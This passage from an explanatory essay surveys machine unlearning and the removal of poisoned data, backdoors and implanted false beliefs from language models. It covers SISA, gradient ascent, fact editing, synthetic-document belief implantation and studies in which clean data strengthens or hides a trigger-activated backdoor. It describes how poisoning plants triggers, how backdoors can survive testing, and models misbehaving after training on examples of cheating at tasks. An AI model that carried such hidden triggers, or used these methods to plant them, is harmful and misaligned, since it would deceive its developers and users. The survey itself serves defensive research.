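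The developer must also find all the false documents. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that any poison left in the data will put the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents like those of Souly and colleagues and the developer found 750, the remaining 250 could be enough to restore the backdoor.

A deletion request can itself be an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds harmful examples to the training data, along with others that hide their effect, and then asks the developer to delete the second group. Perfect retraining without that group produces the model the attacker wanted. The developer therefore has to decide whether to trust a deletion request before carrying it out, as with a forged admission about an assay.

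### Retraining only part of the model

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. The developer also feeds each model its data in slices and saves a copy after each one, so retraining can restart from the last copy made before the deleted example was added. An agent that saves its credences at intervals can retract an observation the same way.

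If the data is split into 20 equal parts, deleting one example means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. This advantage shrinks quickly with more deletions. Ten examples scattered at random fall into about eight of the 20 parts, and 250 would almost certainly reach all of them, so only the slices would still reduce the retraining. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. This suits a simple classifier better than a language model, whose abilities depend on training one large set of weights on a lot of text.

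### Approximate unlearning

Most researchers look for ways to adjust the existing weights. One method continues training on the data the developer wants to keep, in the hope that the influence of the rest will fade. Another retrains only the last few layers of the network. A third, gradient ascent, moves the weights in the direction that increases the error on the deleted examples.

Gradient ascent can easily overshoot. In the one-weight model, the estimate was 4.5 and should go back to 2. A backwards step of the same relative size moves it away from the false reading of 10 by half the distance between them, to 1.75, which is close, but a second step takes it to about −2.4. The method has no natural stopping point because it again confuses retraction with negation, pushing the model away from the withdrawn claim instead of returning it to where it would have been without the claim.

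Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Yoon and colleagues give a common version that uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them can be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

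Guarantees of this kind are much easier to prove for simple models than for large networks. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit carefully chosen data and later ask for its deletion. Some methods with these guarantees track their accumulated error and retrain when it gets too large, so the attackers can force them to retrain far more often, which takes more computation.

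Without a guarantee, the developer has to test the result, and many tests measure the wrong thing. Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers often count unlearning as successful when the model no longer gives the original answer. A model can pass such a test by refusing every question on the subject, even though a retrained model would still give a sensible guess. In the laboratory example, the retrained model should still assign a positive assay roughly the same probability as it would for any other batch.

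TOFU, a benchmark that tests forgetting, compares the altered model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers used it without that comparison. Another benchmark, WMDP, measures whether a model does worse on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, but it doesn't measure the influence of specific documents. In other experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, supposedly forgotten information came back after someone rephrased the question, trained the model a little more, or stored its weights at lower precision.

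Poisoned data makes a better test, because its effects go beyond the examples themselves. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) presented unlearning as a way to clean up a model after a poisoning attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned image classifiers and language models in several ways, then gave seven unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have. None of the methods removed every kind of poison, even with a fairly large computing budget.

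One of their tests needs no harmful behaviour. They added and recorded faint random noise in some training examples, then trained the model. They then measured how strongly the model's sensitivity to small changes in each example lined up with the added noise. The average alignment would be zero for a model trained without the noise. It should also be zero after unlearning, and if it isn't, the examples still have some influence. Unlearning methods can fail this test even if they pass the usual privacy tests, which measure how well one can infer whether an example was in the training data.

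Later results are mixed. In *MUBox* (2025), the success of unlearning in repairing a poisoned model varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, could no longer keep an image classifier accurate when the number of wrongly labelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster's method, which works when the developer has identified only some of the poison, reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), an unlearned model can closely match a retrained one statistically and still respond differently to slightly altered versions of the deleted examples, so a close match may not show that their influence is gone.

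### Editing a single fact

A developer can try to change a single wrong answer directly. Editing methods such as AlphaEdit treat part of the network as a lookup table. They find the pattern of activity that represents the subject of a sentence, then adjust the weights so that this pattern leads to a different answer. The edit takes far less compute than retraining, but it is not guaranteed to remove any of the original data's influence. It also needs a replacement answer, so it cannot withdraw a claim and leave the question open.

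In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply such changes go. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious errors about physics. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. Another model wrote the documents, which included news articles and textbook passages that took the claim for granted.

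To pass, the model had to change its answer to a direct question, use the claim in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and stand by the claim when another model argued against it over four turns. The researchers also checked whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one aspect of a claim without changing what followed from it, and more edits per claim didn't reliably help. This is a serious weakness for retraction, since an edit that removes "the assay was positive" could leave "this supplier sends bad batches" in place. The test was hard, though, because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single sentences for editing, and all the claims were false. An edit that restores a truth might change more of what follows from it, because it would agree with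 the rest of what the model has learned.

When prompted with the claims, the model used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. The synthetic documents worked best. Most claims implanted this way survived both the debate and an instruction telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference. The least plausible claims were implanted less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

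*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Even models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt listed gave way to push-back more easily than models trained on documents about one particular fact. A developer who expects to withdraw a claim should therefore put it in the prompt or a memory store rather than in the training data.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no difference to how strongly the model accepted the claims. A Bayesian agent with an error model would trust a report more or less depending on its source. In this experiment, training on a report was closer to conditioning on the reported fact than to conditioning on a source having reported it.

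### Training on corrections

Since documents can implant a false claim so firmly, a developer might also use them to remove one. One option is to keep the false documents and label them as false. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes informal experiments in which models were trained on documents with different labels. The models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false, but attributing the document to a known fiction author or adding a denial from a credible expert significantly reduced their acceptance of the claims. It makes sense that a plain label has little effect, because it is only one sentence and every sentence after it still trains the model to produce the claim.

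Another option is to train on true data afterwards. Souly and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

Training on data that directly contradicts the false lesson works much faster. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models, then removed one at a time. They inserted the trigger into 1% of ordinary texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty training steps, or about 200 texts with the trigger among 20,000 without it, were enough to remove the backdoor.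 The same training without the trigger had no effect on the backdoors.

This method requires the developer to know the trigger, but removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. This would not yet be reliable protection, because two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

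### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding true data can also strengthen the influence of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data that doesn't visibly contain the trait. But when they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on those lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of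 the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

They found the same pattern in three quite different settings. The table gives the share of responses that showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Mostly or only poisoned data | With clean data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
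| Giving harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a marked digit as a 7 (a small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third row, clean examples replaced most of the poisoned ones, yet the behaviour became more common. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%. Longer training doesn't explain the German result either, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German.

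The following example illustrates an explanation suggested by Clarke and colleagues. Suppose every forged record in a laboratory reads "positive" and carries the same clerk's initials. A model that sees only forged records can't tell whether "positive" goes with the initials or with laboratory records in general. If it then sees thousands of accurate negative records without the initials, only the initials can explain the difference, so the accurate records teach it to write "positive" whenever it sees the initials.

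They express this as a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. Let q measure how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The constants a and c act as counts of imaginary earlier examples without the trait, where a examples show only the task and c examples show only the trigger. Because c is much larger than a, the model at first attributes the trait to the task. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples of the same kind and to 0.76 with 100,000. Any number of unrelated clean examples leaves L at 0.03.

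The experimental results broadly fit the formula. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared. Adding correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the image classifier's error rate slightly, to 6.2%. But the formula doesn't explain why one small model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

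Clean data can also hide a problem without removing it. In another of their experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model misbehave on every prompt. After the researchers added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in ordinary instruction data, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested it without the trigger would have concluded that the ordinary data had fixed the model.

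Apart from the image classifier, these experiments used two small language models, and they mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single round of training. A correction usually comes after the model has trained on the poisoned data, as in the experiments of Souly and Bouger, so it may not have the same effect. The mixed-data experiments do show that a training example has no fixed influence that a developer could measure once and subtract. Its contribution depends on the other examples, as with two records from an assistant who may be tossing coins. Checking a dataset by itself can therefore miss a backdoor that appears only in the full mixture.

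A correction acts as a retraction only if it covers the circumstances in which the false lesson applies. In the laboratory, the developer would have to include honest records that carry the clerk's initials. The developer can't know to do this if nobody has noticed the initials, and retraining helps only if someone has found the forged records.
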